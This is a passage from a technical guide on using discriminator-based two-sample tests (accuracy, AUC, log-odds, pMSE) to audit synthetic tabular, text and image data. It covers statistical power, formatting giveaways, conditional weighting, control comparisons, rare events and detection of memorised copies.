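Cheng and Cloninger give three reasons why a trained discriminator falls short of the true probabilities. The network may be unable to represent them, the training sample is finite, and training may not find the best available solution. Each of these can reduce accuracy and raise log loss, so both measures can understate the difference between the real and synthetic data. A badly overfitted discriminator can have a held-out log loss above ln 2, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

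Both bounds require held-out examples, because a discriminator can be almost perfect on its training records even if P = Q.

The difference in mean log-odds gives no such bound, because doubling every log-odds value would double the statistic without any change in the data. When the scores are the true probabilities, it estimates the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite in the mortgage example because some synthetic records could not occur in the real data.

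### The statistic that statistical agencies use

Statistical agencies release synthetic versions of confidential surveys, and they often judge them by the *propensity score mean squared error* (pMSE). "Propensity score" is their term for the discriminator's score. Woo and colleagues described the method in 2009 for data altered to protect confidentiality, and Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, adapted it to synthetic data. If N is the total number of records and c is the share that are synthetic, then

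pMSE = (1/N) × the sum of (score − c)² over all N records

A discriminator that finds no difference gives every record a score of c, so the pMSE is 0. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the maximum is 0.25. The ten scores above have a pMSE of about 0.031.

The formula doesn't use the labels, so it measures how widely the scores spread, whether or not the high scores belong to synthetic records. Shuffling the labels of the ten examples would leave the pMSE at 0.031, so a permutation test has to retrain the discriminator after each shuffle. Agencies usually calculate the pMSE on the records that trained the discriminator, so the value is above 0 even for perfect synthetic data. Its size means little until the auditor compares it with the value expected by chance.

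For a logistic regression with k parameters, including the intercept, Snoke and colleagues derive that expected value for large samples. If the generator has the right form and its developers fitted it to the same real records that the audit uses, the expected pMSE is

(k − 1)(1 − c)²c / N

which is (k − 1)/(8N) for equal numbers of real and synthetic records. The pMSE then follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 8N.

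If the real and synthetic records are instead two independent samples from one distribution, the expected value is twice as large, (k − 1)/(4N). Suppose the average age is 41.0 in a population but 41.3 in the agency's sample. A generator fitted to that sample draws ages from a distribution with mean 41.3, so its output differs from the sample only because of random variation in the synthetic records. An independent sample would come from the population, whose mean is 41.0, so the random variation in the real sample would count as well. With equal sample sizes, this doubles the variance of the difference. Snoke and colleagues show the same doubling when they compare two synthetic datasets generated from one set of real records.

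One case in their simulations happens to test this argument. The real and synthetic datasets each had 5,000 records and ten columns, and the classifier was a logistic regression with 10 terms for single columns and 45 for pairs. The columns were unrelated in the real population, and the generator copied the averages from the real sample but set every correlation to exactly zero. Zero was correct for the population but not for the sample, which had small accidental correlations. The 45 pair terms should therefore count double and the other ten once, so the pMSE should be (10 + 2 × 45)/55 ≈ 1.82 times the expected value for a fitted generator. The simulated average was 1.81.

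An auditor who compares the synthetic data with a reference sample should use the larger value, (k − 1)/(4N). Even a good generator may score slightly above this, because it also reproduces chance features of its own training sample. The test should count these features because they are a real difference between P and Q.

Many discriminators, such as decision trees, have no fixed number of parameters. For these, Snoke and colleagues estimate the expected value by shuffling the labels and retraining, or by comparing pairs of synthetic datasets from the same generator. They also warn that a tree with no splits gives a pMSE of 0 for any data, while a very large tree gives scores near 0 and 1 even for perfect synthetic data, which leaves little room for the pMSE to rise when the data are bad.

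Agencies often report the pMSE divided by its expected value. In the simulations, this ratio was close to 1 for correct synthetic data. It was 21 when the generator ignored correlations of 0.1 between the columns, and 158 when it ignored correlations of 0.9. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) offers a rule of thumb, based on experience, that data with a ratio below 10 give useful results and data with a ratio below 30 are generally usable.

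Such rules need to take sample size into account. Snoke and colleagues say that their standardised measures do not depend on it, but this is true only when the synthetic data are correct. For a fixed flaw, the pMSE approaches a constant as the samples grow, while the value expected from correct synthetic data shrinks towards zero, so the ratio of the two keeps growing. A flaw that gives a ratio of 9 with 10,000 records would give a ratio of about 81 with 100,000.

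### How much does the choice matter?

Friedman expected little difference between standard choices such as the chi-squared, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Mann–Whitney and t-tests. Accuracy, however, can need over 50% more test examples than the AUC or mean log-odds. Suppose the real and synthetic scores are normally distributed with slightly different means, and the discriminator is optimal, with an accuracy of 0.55. For 80% power at the 5% level, accuracy needs about 620 test examples, compared with about 410 for the AUC and 390 for mean log-odds.

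How much power is lost by using accuracy instead of log-odds depends on how the distributions differ. Cheng and Cloninger compared a normal distribution with one in which 8% of the examples came from a narrow bump in the tail. Assuming perfect scores, they divided each statistic's average value by its standard deviation; a higher ratio means more power. The ratio was 0.2714 for log-odds and 0.2594 for accuracy, so accuracy would need only about 9% more examples to match the power of log-odds.

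With trained networks, the log-odds test had more power than accuracy on the bump and on a difference in spread, but the two were comparable on a simple shift in the mean. In theory, the log-odds test should have done better than this, and perhaps it didn't because the networks' log-odds were noisy. On handwritten digits, where some of one sample came from a generative network, the log-odds test had the highest power at every sample size. With a better generator, accuracy did about as well once there were 300 examples in total, half of them used for training.

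Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, make a stronger case for log-odds. They show that the average log-odds over one of the samples approximates the likelihood ratio, the most powerful statistic when both distributions are known. Their proof requires the scores to converge to the true probabilities everywhere at once, a condition they call strong and artificial. Their test outperformed accuracy tests in simulations with 100 or more columns, but this may be partly because the accuracy tests used two-fold cross-validation, which trained each discriminator on only half of the data.

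One of those simulations supports Friedman. The two distributions differed only in the shape of one column out of 100. The log-odds test did best when it used a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), but the same statistic detected no difference when it used a support vector machine, another common classifier.

*Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2021) also concludes that the discriminator matters more than the statistic. The researchers generated 1,000 correct synthetic versions of a survey and 1,000 in which the columns were unrelated, then measured the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. With two columns, the gap was 39 for pMSE, 17 for accuracy and 16 for a rank statistic similar to the AUC. These gaps are so large that any of the three statistics would detect the fault every time. In this comparison,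 the KS distance was twice the amount by which accuracy exceeded one half, because the best cut-off was 1/2.

So Friedman was right about where an auditor should put most of her effort, but accuracy is still wasteful when the difference is small and test examples are scarce. The AUC is a better default for the test. It needs only slightly more examples than log-odds in the normal case, and it doesn't depend on calibration or on one overconfident mistake. If a poor discriminator gives the synthetic examples both the highest and the lowest scores, the AUC can miss a difference that the KS distance would detect. Accuracy and log loss are more useful for reporting the size of a difference, because each gives a lower bound on a known distance.

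## How can an auditor tell a meaningful difference from a superficial one?

A discriminator uses whatever best separates the two samples, which may be a difference nobody cares about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found this when they tested DCGAN, an early type of image generator, on photographs of bedrooms and faces. Their generators ranged from small networks trained for one pass over the data to large ones trained for 200, and the pictures ranged from poor to convincing. But discriminators that worked directly on the pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly every time, because even the convincing pictures contained a checkerboard-like pattern.

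Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed every image, real and generated, through ResNet-34, a neural network already trained to classify natural photographs. They gave the discriminator that network's output, a list of numbers called a *feature representation*, instead of the pixels. The results now varied between generators. They believed the new rankings could help developers choose a generator, though they found this hard to check objectively.

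### What a pretrained network can hide

A fixed feature representation can hide differences between two distributions. If the network gives the same features to a clean image and one with a checkerboard pattern, no discriminator can use those features to separate them, so matching features don't prove that the images match. The representation doesn't cause false alarms, because equal distributions also have equal feature distributions.

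Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that this loss is likely, because networks that learn to recognise objects also learn to ignore the small flaws in texture and geometry that generators often produce.

The result also depends on which network extracts the image features. Ristori and colleagues studied eleven generators trained on ImageNet photographs. They compared a standard distance between real and generated features with how often people misjudged whether an image was real. A smaller distance should mean more mistakes, so the correlation should be negative. It was −0.76 with features from DINOv2 but +0.52 with those from SimCLRv2. An auditor using SimCLRv2 would have tended to prefer the generators that fooled fewer people.

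Ristori and colleagues also trained discriminators on the raw images, one for each generator. Each discriminator learned the artefacts of its own generator and often detected almost none of the images from the others. An auditor therefore needs to train a new discriminator whenever the generator changes.

An auditor of images can run the test on both pixels and features. If only the pixel test rejects, the difference is probably in fine detail. This can still matter, because a model trained on the pixels could learn to reproduce a checkerboard pattern that people barely notice.

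### Giveaways in tables and text

The auditor should compare the records in the same form the next model will receive them. If the audit's own handling of the files adds a feature that lets the classifier tell the samples apart, she should remove it. If the feature will be in the training data, she should either count it as a difference or remove it from the audit and have the developer remove it from the training data.

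| Giveaway | How to match or remove it | When to leave it in |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Round both datasets to the same precision | The next model will train on the unrounded values |
| Missing-value codes | Use the same code in both datasets | The synthetic data have gaps in the wrong places, or no gaps |
| Impossible combinations | Correct the generator, or delete the records | The records will be in the training data |
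| Length | Pair real and synthetic texts of similar length | The next model is meant to learn how long a text should be |
| Markup and spacing | Convert both datasets to one format | The next model will see the markup |
| Truncation | Cut both datasets by the same rule | The generator itself stopped in mid-sentence |
| Topic | Pair or weight examples by topic | The synthetic data should have the same mix of topics |

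Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, found that a discriminator learned to classify census records as synthetic when their education values were fractions. The real data record education as a whole number, but the generator, TabSyn, also produced fractions. Rounding would fix this, but if the auditor rounds only her own copy, she is approving a different dataset from the one the developer will use.

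Missing values are harder to fix. A generator that learned from complete records produces no gaps, so a single blank identifies a record as real. In *OmniSynth*, Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) point out that most quality metrics ignore missing values or drop incomplete records first. Training the generator only on complete records doesn't solve the problem either, since *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025) shows that those records alone do not capture the real distribution. *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes one remedy. For each column with gaps, the researchers added a yes/no column marking where values were missing, filled the gaps, and trained the generator. They then used the markers to put the gaps back.

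Impossible combinations of values are usually real faults. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) measures the percentage of synthetic records that break a known rule, for example that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level must exceed the minimum. The rules can be equations, inequalities or logical dependencies between columns. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to find all three kinds automatically.

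The heart failure researchers deleted synthetic patients whose systolic blood pressure was below their diastolic pressure. Deletion removes the impossible records but can distort the remaining data. Suppose that 20% of real customers have a mortgage in the earlier example, where the generator fills in the two columns independently. Then 4% of synthetic customers have both a mortgage and payments, 64% have neither, and the other 32% are impossible. After the auditor deletes the impossible ones, only 4/68, or about 6%, of the remaining customers have a mortgage. A generator with the rules built in, like those in *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), never breaks them, but an auditor should still check that its proportions match the real data.

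In text, formatting alone can be almost as revealing as the checkerboard. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. In one collection of paper abstracts, the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes were enough to distinguish the two classes with an AUC of 0.996. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text. In a related collection, a rule that labeled a text as human if it contained a double space was 99% accurate.

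Voznyuk and Grabovoy then gave both classes the same spacing and punctuation style. In that second collection, the average F1 score of a classifier that used 27 surface features, but not the words themselves, fell from 0.997 to 0.729. In some other collections, formatting barely distinguished the classes, but a classifier using word frequencies still separated them almost perfectly. The machine-written texts differed in vocabulary and average word length, which are real differences in style that a model could learn.

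A model can learn from line breaks only if its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, preserves them. The language model RoBERTa, whose tokenizer does, scored at least 0.995 on the three collections of abstracts in which line breaks gave away the text's source. DeBERTa-v3, whose tokenizer discards them, scored between 0.69 and 0.77. If the model to be trained on the data has a tokenizer that discards line breaks, the auditor can safely remove them before testing. If its tokenizer keeps them, the developer should correct the training text as well.

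Cleaning scripts can leave similar traces. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social media posts about disasters, found a retweet marker with no user name after it in 10.8% of the machine-written posts and in none of the human ones. The cleaning step had deleted user names from the machine-written posts but left the markers.

To prevent a discriminator from relying on length, *Detecting the Machine* (2026) pairs each human answer with a machine-written one whose word count is within 20% of the human answer's. A discriminator could still use length if the machine-written answer were usually the longer of the two. Pairing also leaves out answers that have no match. If the developer trains on those too, the next model may learn to write at the wrong length, so the auditor should separately report the lengths of all the answers before pairing.

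*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) cuts each text at the first sentence end after 150 words, so that the classifier cannot use missing final punctuation to identify the class.

### When topics, prompts or labels differ

Two datasets can differ because they answer different questions, even if the answers to each question match. The wording of a prompt can also create differences. In *CrisisFake*, an em dash appeared in 21.3% of the machine-written posts with an emotional framing, but in only 0.3% of those without it. In tabular data, the proportion of each label can cause the same problem. If 1% of real transactions are fraudulent and a developer deliberately generates a dataset that is half fraud, an ordinary test will detect that change.

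A *conditional two-sample test* asks whether the responses have the same distribution once the auditor has accounted for the topic, prompt or label. One method gives each synthetic example a weight, called a *density ratio*, equal to the frequency of its topic in the real data divided by its frequency in the synthetic data. Suppose a dataset of questions and answers covers two topics:

| Topic | Share of real examples | Share of synthetic examples | Weight of each synthetic example |
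|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 80% | 40% | 0.8/0.4 = 2 |
| Tax | 20% | 60% | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 |

Suppose first that the real and synthetic answers on each topic match perfectly. A discriminator that labels every cooking answer real and every tax answer synthetic correctly labels 80% of the real examples and 60% of the synthetic ones. Its accuracy is 70%, even though the generator answered every question correctly.

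*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* replaces this with a weighted accuracy:

½ × (share of real examples called real) + ½ × (total weight of the synthetic examples called synthetic, divided by the number of synthetic examples)

For this discriminator, the first share is 0.8 and the second is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, so the weighted accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, which is chance level. When the answers match, any discriminator scores 0.5, however much it relies on the topic.

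Now suppose a filing deadline appears in 70% of the real tax answers but only 20% of the synthetic ones. The best discriminator labels a tax answer synthetic if it has no deadline, and labels everything else real. Ordinary accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, because the difference in topics already accounts for most of it. Weighted accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. With 500 test examples from each dataset, 55% is more than seven standard errors above chance. The auditor should use the same weights when she trains the discriminator, so that it learns differences in the answers instead of the topics.

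With two topics, she could run a separate test on each. Weights are more useful when there are many topics or when each prompt is different. A second classifier, trained only on the prompts, can estimate the weights. If it is trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts and gives a prompt a score of s, that prompt's weight is (1 − s)/s. *General Frameworks* recommends using different data to estimate the weights and to test the answers, and reports that the normal approximation worked well when 80% of the data set aside for these two steps went to estimating the weights.

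This method can't compare a real topic that never appears in the synthetic data. If a topic makes up 20% of the real data but 0.1% of the synthetic data, each synthetic example on that topic has a weight of 200, so a few answers can determine the result. Capping the weights makes the result more stable but less accurate.

A more basic obstacle arises when the conditioning variable is continuous, such as a numerical representation of a prompt. *General Frameworks* proves that in this case, a test that controls false alarms for every possible pair of continuous distributions has no useful power. No two prompts are identical, so the auditor never sees a real and a synthetic answer to the same one. She has to make a further assumption, such as that similar prompts have similar answers.

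A conditional test also covers less than an ordinary one because it leaves out differences in topic mix. The synthetic answers above would still give a model three times as much tax material as it should have. Weighting by topic makes sense if the developer chose that mix deliberately, but if the mix was an accident, the auditor should report it as a fault.

### Two control comparisons

An auditor can check the procedure by first comparing real data with real data, where she knows both samples come from the same distribution. She splits the reference sample into two random halves, labels one synthetic, and runs the whole test. Accuracy should be close to 50%, and over many random splits a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the time. If it rejects more often, the likely causes are leaks between the training and test sets or examples that are not independent.

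The halves must not contain the same records. Zhu and colleagues used an exact copy of the real data as their baseline for perfect synthetic data. An exact copy works for many metrics, but in a classifier test, the training set may contain a held-out record's copy with the opposite label. A discriminator that memorises its training data would then be wrong more often than right.

This control can miss formatting problems, because both halves have the same format. A stricter version passes one half through the same cleaning and export steps as the synthetic data. If the discriminator can then separate the halves, those steps have introduced a difference it can detect.

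The second control compares real data with real data that the auditor has deliberately damaged, for instance by shuffling one column, adding noise or blanking out values. The test should detect the damage. Zhu and colleagues tried such changes on two health datasets, repeating each one 100 times at several sample sizes. Their overall scores for fidelity and for missing values fell as the damage increased, but a metric that compares correlations between pairs of columns barely changed when they altered those correlations. Without this control, an auditor might have taken the metric's good score as evidence that the relationships between columns were intact.

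### A case where the gap was a nuisance

*Dataset inference* tests whether a language model was trained on a particular collection of text. An author supplies the suspected texts and others that the model cannot have seen, and an arbiter checks whether the model predicts the suspected texts unusually well. The comparison is fair only if the two collections are otherwise alike.

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tested this by randomly dividing a single blogger's posts into two collections. The model had been trained on neither, so this was a real-against-real control. A small discriminator separated snippets from the two collections with an AUC of between 52.0% and 58.6%, and dataset inference wrongly indicated every time that the model had been trained on the posts. Grouped examples are a likelier explanation for this than the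 distribution shift between posts that Zhao and colleagues propose, because they divided the posts at random. Snippets from one post share its subject and vocabulary, and the AUC was generally higher when the researchers took more snippets from each post.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the unseen posts with synthetic text and used a discriminator to measure how much it differed from the author's writing. Paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, were easy to detect, with an AUC of 99.0%. They used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" far too often. The researchers got much closer to the author's writing by training a model on some of the author's snippets and having it write the second halves of others. When they compared these with the real second halves, the AUC fell to 52.2%. The real and synthetic endings in each pair followed the same opening, so topic and position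 in the text matched by design.

Even this small gap could cause a false accusation, so the method uses two discriminators. The first receives only the text, while the second also receives a measure of how well the suspected model predicts it. If the second does significantly better, the improvement must come from the model's behaviour. The added information raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for blog posts the model had trained on, but only from 53.8% to 53.9% for posts it had not seen. In a larger test, the method gave the right answer for all 16 collections, both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it had not.

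An auditor can use the same design by training one discriminator on the nuisance features alone, such as length and formatting, and another on the complete records, then testing whether the second does better. This works only if the nuisance differences are small. With the paraphrases, the first discriminator could tell the samples apart so well from the text alone that the second had almost no room to improve, and the method failed to identify the texts the model had trained on.

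### Finding where the difference is

Friedman regarded a rejection as a reason to examine the data further, and recommended decision trees for this because they show which ranges of values separate the samples. With other discriminators, the simplest approach is to read the test examples with the most extreme scores. Synthetic records with scores near 1 show patterns the generator produced that are not in the real data, and real records with scores near 0 show patterns it failed to reproduce.

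The auditor can also measure *permutation importance*, which is how much worse the discriminator performs after she shuffles one column's values across the test records. Kapar and colleagues found that age, working hours, years of education and a survey weight were among the most important columns in their census data. The ranking was similar across ten synthetic datasets from the same generator, so it was not due to chance in one sample.

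A column can be important to the discriminator even if its own values are right. In the original mortgage example, shuffling either column reduces the best discriminator's accuracy from 75% to 50%, although only the combination of the two columns is wrong.

Kapar and colleagues found a similar fault in a synthetic record with a score of 0.96, which described a 17-year-old who had left school after seventh or eighth grade. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds in the data had that level of education, and the people who had it were 49 on average. Kapar and colleagues explained the score with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns by averaging each column's contribution over many combinations of the others. A version that treated the columns as independent attributed the score mostly to age, while one that accounted for the relationships between columns attributed it about equally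 to age and education.

Kapar and colleagues also searched for small changes that would make the record look real. One solution raised the education level from 4 to 8. Another kept the education level but changed the age to 22 and added 15 working hours a week. All four solutions also changed the survey weight from 261,872.28 to a whole number. The researchers explain this as keeping the weight consistent with the other columns, but the decimals alone may have revealed that the record was synthetic.

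For images, a saliency map shows which pixels contributed most to the classifier's score. Ristori and colleagues used such maps to find the artefacts that each generator produced.

An explanation of this kind is still a guess about the cause, and the auditor can test it by changing only the suspected feature. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation style of human ones without changing any words. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. For one public detector, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of its correct decisions, beyond the placebo's effect. Another detector's average score hardly changed on the same abstracts, so not every discriminator relies on a giveaway that is present in the data.

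## What does it mean if the test finds no difference?

When the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the two distributions may be equal. They may also differ by too little to detect with the number of test examples, or in a way the discriminator did not learn. The auditor can't tell from the p-value which of these is true. A p-value of 0.4 does not mean there is a 40% chance that the distributions are equal.

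The test can find no difference even when the datasets differ. Suppose a discriminator's true accuracy is 0.52, so the total variation distance is at least 0.04. With 1,000 test examples, a test at the 5% level would miss this difference about 65% of the time. According to Friedman, after such a result, the same samples are unlikely to reveal much about how the distributions differ.

A pass is good evidence for a generator only if the test would probably have caught a bad one. *Conformal C2ST* warns that a generator can pass the ordinary test because the test has low power. It argues that a pass under its own method is more trustworthy because a weak classifier never causes extra false alarms. But avoiding false alarms doesn't make a test more likely to catch a bad generator, so the argument has to rest on the method's extra power.

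### What an auditor loses by using a classifier

Ramdas and colleagues calculated the loss of power for a simple case where both distributions are multivariate normal and differ only in their means. The standard direct test is Hotelling's, which measures the distance between the two sample means in units of the data's spread. The corresponding classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which puts a flat boundary halfway between the sample means. They trained LDA on half the data and measured its accuracy on the other half.

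The benchmark is the minimax power, the highest power that any test can guarantee against every difference of a given size. Let n be the total number of records, half of each kind, d the number of columns, and Δ the distance between the true means in units of spread. For small differences and many columns,

best possible power ≈ Φ( nΔ²/√(32d) − z )

power of LDA accuracy ≈ Φ( nΔ²/√(32πd) − z )

where Φ and z have the same meaning as in the earlier power formula. The 2016 paper reached this form by approximation, and an expanded version with Ilmun Kim, which Ramdas and colleagues published in 2021, proved the constants.

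Both formulas depend on n, d and Δ in the same way, so the classifier test achieves the best possible rate. The only difference is the π, so LDA needs √π ≈ 1.77 times as many records for the same power. (An early version of the paper by Rosenblatt and colleagues put this factor at 6.3 or more, based on the 2016 approximations.) If the best test has 80% power, the LDA test has about 40% on the same data.

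The factor of 1.77 is the product of two losses. Splitting the data contributes a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, and scoring each prediction only as right or wrong contributes √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) confirms that LDA does not cause the loss. A statistic based on LDA's continuous output has the same power as Hotelling's test against small differences in large samples. In simulations it also did about as well as Hotelling's test, while the accuracy tests did worse.

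The theory also shows why an accuracy close to 50% is weak evidence that the real and synthetic data have the same distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 records with 1,000 columns, and the means differ by just enough for the best test to have 80% power. The best possible discriminator would be right only about 54% of the time, and LDA trained on 5,000 of the records would be right about 51% of the time.

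Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for classifiers in general, the test's power approaches 100% as the samples grow if the classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount. This result doesn't apply if the classifier can't learn the difference at all.

### Simulations with small samples

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared accuracy tests with direct tests on samples as small as those in brain-imaging studies. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated 40 records with 23 columns and shifted every column's mean by the same amount in one group. They used a permutation test for every statistic. The direct tests detected the shift more often than tests based on the accuracy of LDA or a support vector machine, especially when the shift was medium-sized.

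The gap was smaller when the data had heavy tails. Neither approach had a clear advantage when the shift was along a direction in which the data varied little. In the published version of the paper, Rosenblatt and colleagues added direct tests for any difference between distributions and found similar results with 400 records and 230 columns.

In brain recordings from about 200 people who had listened to voices and other sounds, a direct test found 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to voices than to the other sounds. An accuracy test found 441 regions, 399 of which the direct test had also found.

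Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest four causes:

- **Coarseness.** With 40 examples, accuracy can take only about 40 values, so the test can't use its full 5% allowance for false alarms. In a binomial test, for example, the chance of 26 or more correct answers is 4.0% and the chance of 25 or more is 7.7%, so the auditor has to require 26.
- **The choice of differences.** The simulations mostly shifted the means, which is what many of the direct tests look for.
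- **Wasted data.** This is the cost of holding out examples for testing.
- **Regularisation.** This is the restraint that stops a classifier from fitting noise, and the amount that is best for prediction can be too much for testing.

Coarseness probably explains little of the gap. Breaking ties at random, which raises the false positive rate to the full 5%, improved power only slightly, and coarseness matters even less in an audit with thousands of test examples. The choice of differences matters more. Hotelling's test would not detect the problem in the mortgage data, because both columns have the right averages.

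But classifier tests can also have less power than direct tests when the means are equal. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) used a benchmark called Blob, in which both samples form a grid of clusters and only the shapes of the clusters differ. Two classifier tests that used half of the sample for training had less power than adaptive kernel tests, which are based on the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier.

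Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that some direct test always has more power than an accuracy test. That may be true, but an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with the data won't know which one to choose. Ramdas and colleagues give more practical advice. They recommend a specialised test if data are scarce and the auditor can say what difference she is looking for, and a flexible classifier if data are plentiful and complex and she can't.

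### Which discriminator suits which difference?

With unlimited data, many discriminators can detect any difference, but with a limited sample each detects some kinds better than others. Friedman recommends nearest-neighbour or kernel methods when the distributions differ in a large share of the columns, and decision trees when they differ in only a few. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a tree classifier beat a direct test, and note that the simulated shift affected few columns. They also suggest that neural networks did well in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments because the networks had enough examples, relative to the number of dimensions, to learn useful features.

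| Suspected difference | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averages shifted in many columns | LDA or Hotelling's test | Misses differences that leave the averages unchanged |
| Most columns differ in some way | Nearest neighbours or a kernel method | Matching columns add noise to the distances |
| A few columns out of many differ | Decision trees | Can miss small differences spread over many columns |
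| Wrong combinations of values | Random forest or neural network | Needs examples of each combination |
| Patterns in text or images | Neural network | Needs a lot of training data |
| A known rare event | Count the event | Finds only the events on the auditor's list |

The wrong classifier can make the test useless. Given enough mortgage data, a logistic regression with one term for each column gives every record a score of about 1/2, because neither column on its own differs between the real and synthetic data. Adding a term for the combination of the two columns solves the problem. A decision tree can also fail if it stops growing when no single split improves its predictions, because splitting on either column alone gives no improvement.

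### When a rare event disappears

Suppose 1% of real patient records mention a certain drug reaction, none of the synthetic records do, and the two datasets otherwise match. The total variation distance is 0.01, so the best possible classifier accuracy is 0.505. By the sample-size formula, the binomial accuracy test needs about 62,000 test examples for 80% power at the 5% level.

The auditor needs far fewer records if she counts mentions of the reaction directly. If the null hypothesis is true, each record that mentions the reaction is equally likely to be real or synthetic, so the chance that five such records are all real is 1/32, or about 3%. She can therefore reject the null hypothesis if she finds at least five and all of them are real. For an 80% chance of finding that many, she needs about 675 real records and the same number of synthetic ones, 1,350 in total.

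Both tests use the same information, but one needs 46 times as many examples because even the best discriminator is barely more accurate than chance. It labels a record real if it mentions the reaction and synthetic otherwise, since records that don't mention the reaction are very slightly more likely to be synthetic. With 675 test records of each kind, it correctly labels all the synthetic records and about seven of the real ones, which is about seven more than half of the total. The binomial test requires about 30 more than half.

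This threshold is much too high here. The binomial test treats each record's label as a coin toss, so it allows for a test set that happens to contain extra synthetic records. A discriminator that labels nearly everything synthetic would do well on such a test set without having learned anything. But that can't happen here, because the auditor chose exactly 675 real and 675 synthetic records.

A permutation test on the same predictions corrects this. Shuffling the labels keeps 675 of each kind, so the number of correct answers depends only on how many records mentioning the reaction get the label "real". The p-value is the same as in the counting test, and 1,350 examples are again enough.

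The normal approximation that Ramdas and colleagues use also avoids the inflated threshold, because it estimates the variance separately for the real and synthetic records. But it is unreliable with so few events. It would reject the null hypothesis if the reaction were mentioned three times, all in real records, even though three mentions would all fall in real records by chance one time in eight.

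Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing via classification*, give a general formula. Let s be the difference between the shares of real and synthetic records that the discriminator labels real. Let τ be the share of records it labels real multiplied by the share it labels synthetic. (They take the smaller of the values for the two distributions.) The number of test examples that is enough for a given error rate is proportional to

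(1/s) × (1 + τ/s)

If the discriminator labels half of the records real, τ is 1/4 and the number grows like 1/s² as s shrinks. If it labels only the rare records real, τ is at most about s, and the number grows only like 1/s. Gerber and colleagues conclude that a discriminator for testing should maximise the test's power instead of classification accuracy. They also prove that with a suitable discriminator, accuracy tests achieve the best possible rate, or close to it, for several broad classes of distributions.

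In practice, a discriminator trained in the usual way may not be so lopsided. The correct score for a record that doesn't mention the reaction is 0.5025, and a trained discriminator's scores will scatter around that value. If half of them fall below 1/2, accuracy drops to 0.5025 and the test needs about 247,000 examples. Shuffling the labels no longer helps, because the discriminator's answers on these records vary like coin tosses. The AUC also does badly, because it depends only on how the scores rank, not on how extreme they are. If the scores of records that don't mention the reaction are random, a test based on the AUC needs about 82,000 examples.

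A better cut-off can solve this problem. For instance, if the auditor counts a record as real only when its score is below 0.1, nearly all the records that don't mention the reaction should get the same label. She has to choose the cut-off before she sees the test scores. The difference in mean log-odds also works better here, because it gives more weight to extreme scores. But the discriminator first has to learn that the reaction matters, and 1,000 real training records contain only about ten examples of it.

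Counting avoids training a classifier, but the auditor must know which events to count. She can check a long list, because the number of test examples she needs grows slowly with the number of events. If she checks 1,000 possible events and divides her 5% allowance for false positives equally among them, she needs 15 occurrences of the missing event instead of five, which takes about 3,600 test examples.

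### When the generator copies its training data

A generator that copies random training records can pass the test for much the same reason. Suppose the generator was trained on 100,000 distinct records, and the auditor trains her discriminator on 1,000 synthetic records and 1,000 from the reference sample. The copied records are random draws from the real distribution, so the discriminator can identify a copy only if the same record was among its synthetic training records. This is true of about 1% of the synthetic test records, so its accuracy is at most about 0.505, the same as in the drug example.

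Counting duplicates is again more effective. If the auditor draws 2,000 synthetic records in total, she should find about 20 pairs of exact duplicates. A reference sample of the same size would have none if real records are all distinct. If some real records repeat, she can use the number of duplicates in the reference sample to estimate how many to expect.

If she has the generator's training data, she can also count how many synthetic records exactly match a training record and compare that number with the number of matches in the reference sample. Both counts would miss a generator that adds a little noise to each copy, but the nearest-neighbour comparison described earlier would still detect it.

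The auditor can build this comparison into the classifier test by giving the discriminator one more column, the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour in the generator's training data. Exact copies have a distance of zero, so the discriminator can identify them easily. The distance should use features that place near-copies close together. Pixel distance, for example, can be large between two images that differ only by a small shift in position.

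*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) evaluates copying separately from fidelity (whether synthetic records look like typical real ones) and diversity (whether they cover the variety of the real data). A generator can score perfectly on both fidelity and diversity by resampling its training data, and Alaa and colleagues found that some well-known generators scored highly because they had memorised real records. Their third measure, authenticity, treats the generator's output as a mixture of new records and slightly noisy copies, and uses distances to the training data to estimate the share of new records.

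### When every difference is significant

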